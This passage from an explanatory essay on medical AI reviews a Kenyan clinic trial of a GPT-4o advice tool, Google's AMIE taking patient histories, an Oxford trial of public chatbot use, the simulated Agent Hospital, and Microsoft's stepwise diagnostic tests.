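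The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. It occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. These rates can't be compared directly because the two groups were spread very unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients with the tool and only 24 without it. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore didn't show that patients did better with the tool, and it made a large benefit unlikely, since the most optimistic estimate was 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients.

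Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits were more likely to rate the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the clinical officer had used the tool. But the trial found no clear improvement in several specific decisions, such as diagnosing malnutrition in children or giving the right antibiotics to patients with a fever.

The effect on health may have been weak because about 98% of patients did well anyway, which left little to improve. Another possible reason is that clinical officers often ignored the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. The clinical officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases and not at all in 23.2%. The experts thought the officers' response was justified in only 28.4%.

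This trial shows that a model can give mostly sound advice about real patients, and that such advice may do little for their health in the following two weeks. It doesn't show that models can't learn clinical judgement from text. GPT-4o was far from the best model available even when the trial ended, and most of the patients had infections or other everyday complaints that seldom require a specialist's judgement.

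### Getting the story from the patient

In the Kenyan trial, a person still questioned and examined every patient. Google has tested whether its medical chatbot, AMIE, can do the questioning. In earlier tests on published cases, AMIE received a full case summary and offered ten possible diagnoses. In 2026 it took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital, while physicians watched every chat. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a chat for any of the safety reasons set in advance, but corrected or added to as many as six. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. It was also too small to rule out rare dangers. Even if 3% of such chats needed stopping, a sample of 98 would have about a 5% chance of including none.

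Results are worse when people use a chatbot on their own. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes a randomized trial by a team led by the University of Oxford, which wrote ten medical scenarios with doctors. People who consulted a language model made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an internet search. The main problem was that people left out important details or misunderstood the answers, rather than that the models lacked medical knowledge, since they did well when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. An experienced doctor knows that patients do this and asks again in a different way. The trial used general chatbots that had not been trained to take a history, and AMIE's results suggest that such training helps.

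### Practice on invented patients

AI Consult gave Penda's clinical officers a kind of practice. During the 2025 study, the share of visits in which AI Consult's first response was red fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that the officers were learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged. GPT-4o did not learn from those visits, because its weights stayed the same. Any improvement in its responses came from Penda's staff changing its instructions.

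Researchers have tried to let programs learn from their own cases. The best-known attempt is *Agent Hospital* (2024) by Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University. Language models play the patients, nurses and doctors in a simulated hospital. The program gives each patient a disease and generates matching symptoms and test results. A simulated doctor then examines and diagnoses the patient and recommends treatment.

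The AI doctor keeps two kinds of notes, while its weights stay the same. Cases it handled correctly go into a library of records, which works somewhat like a human doctor's memory of earlier patients. When it makes a mistake, it compares its answer with the correct one, writes down a general lesson and keeps the lesson if it helps on a second try at the case. For each new patient, the program finds the most similar records and the most relevant lessons and adds them to the model's input.

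The simulated doctors improved as they treated more patients. After about 10,000 cases, which Li and colleagues estimated would take a human doctor at least two years, one of them also scored 93% on exam questions about lung diseases. What it had learned was therefore useful outside the simulation, but only for answering exam questions, and that result can't show that the program would do better with real patients.

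A simulated hospital gives better feedback on diagnosis than a real one in one way, because the program has chosen the disease and the simulated doctor always finds out at once whether it was right. But a simulated patient can have only the symptoms that another language model associates with the disease. If textbooks describe an illness too neatly, the simulated patients will match those descriptions, and the doctor will become good at diagnosing textbook cases. Watson's trainers had the same problem when they replaced real patients with invented ones. Feedback on treatment is weaker still, because a simulation can only repeat what its makers already believe about which treatments work.

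Microsoft's stepwise test could provide somewhat more realistic practice. It used cases of real patients whose diagnoses doctors had established. A developer could reward a model for reaching the right diagnosis with few tests, although 304 unusual cases would not be enough for it to learn ordinary medicine.

A program that compared new patients with records of earlier ones would not have to rely on textbook descriptions of symptoms, but an irrelevant resemblance to an earlier patient could mislead it, just as it misleads doctors. The program could check more cases than a person can remember, which should help if it compares the right features. Laboratory results could then show which of its diagnoses were wrong. Confounding by indication would still make it hard to learn which treatments work, because doctors choose treatments based on a patient's condition, which may also affect the outcome.

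字母榜 reports that Microsoft plans to let real patients use MAI-DxO directly in a study with an American medical center. If the researchers also learn what happened to those patients afterwards, they will have the kind of feedback that both Watson and the simulated doctors lacked.
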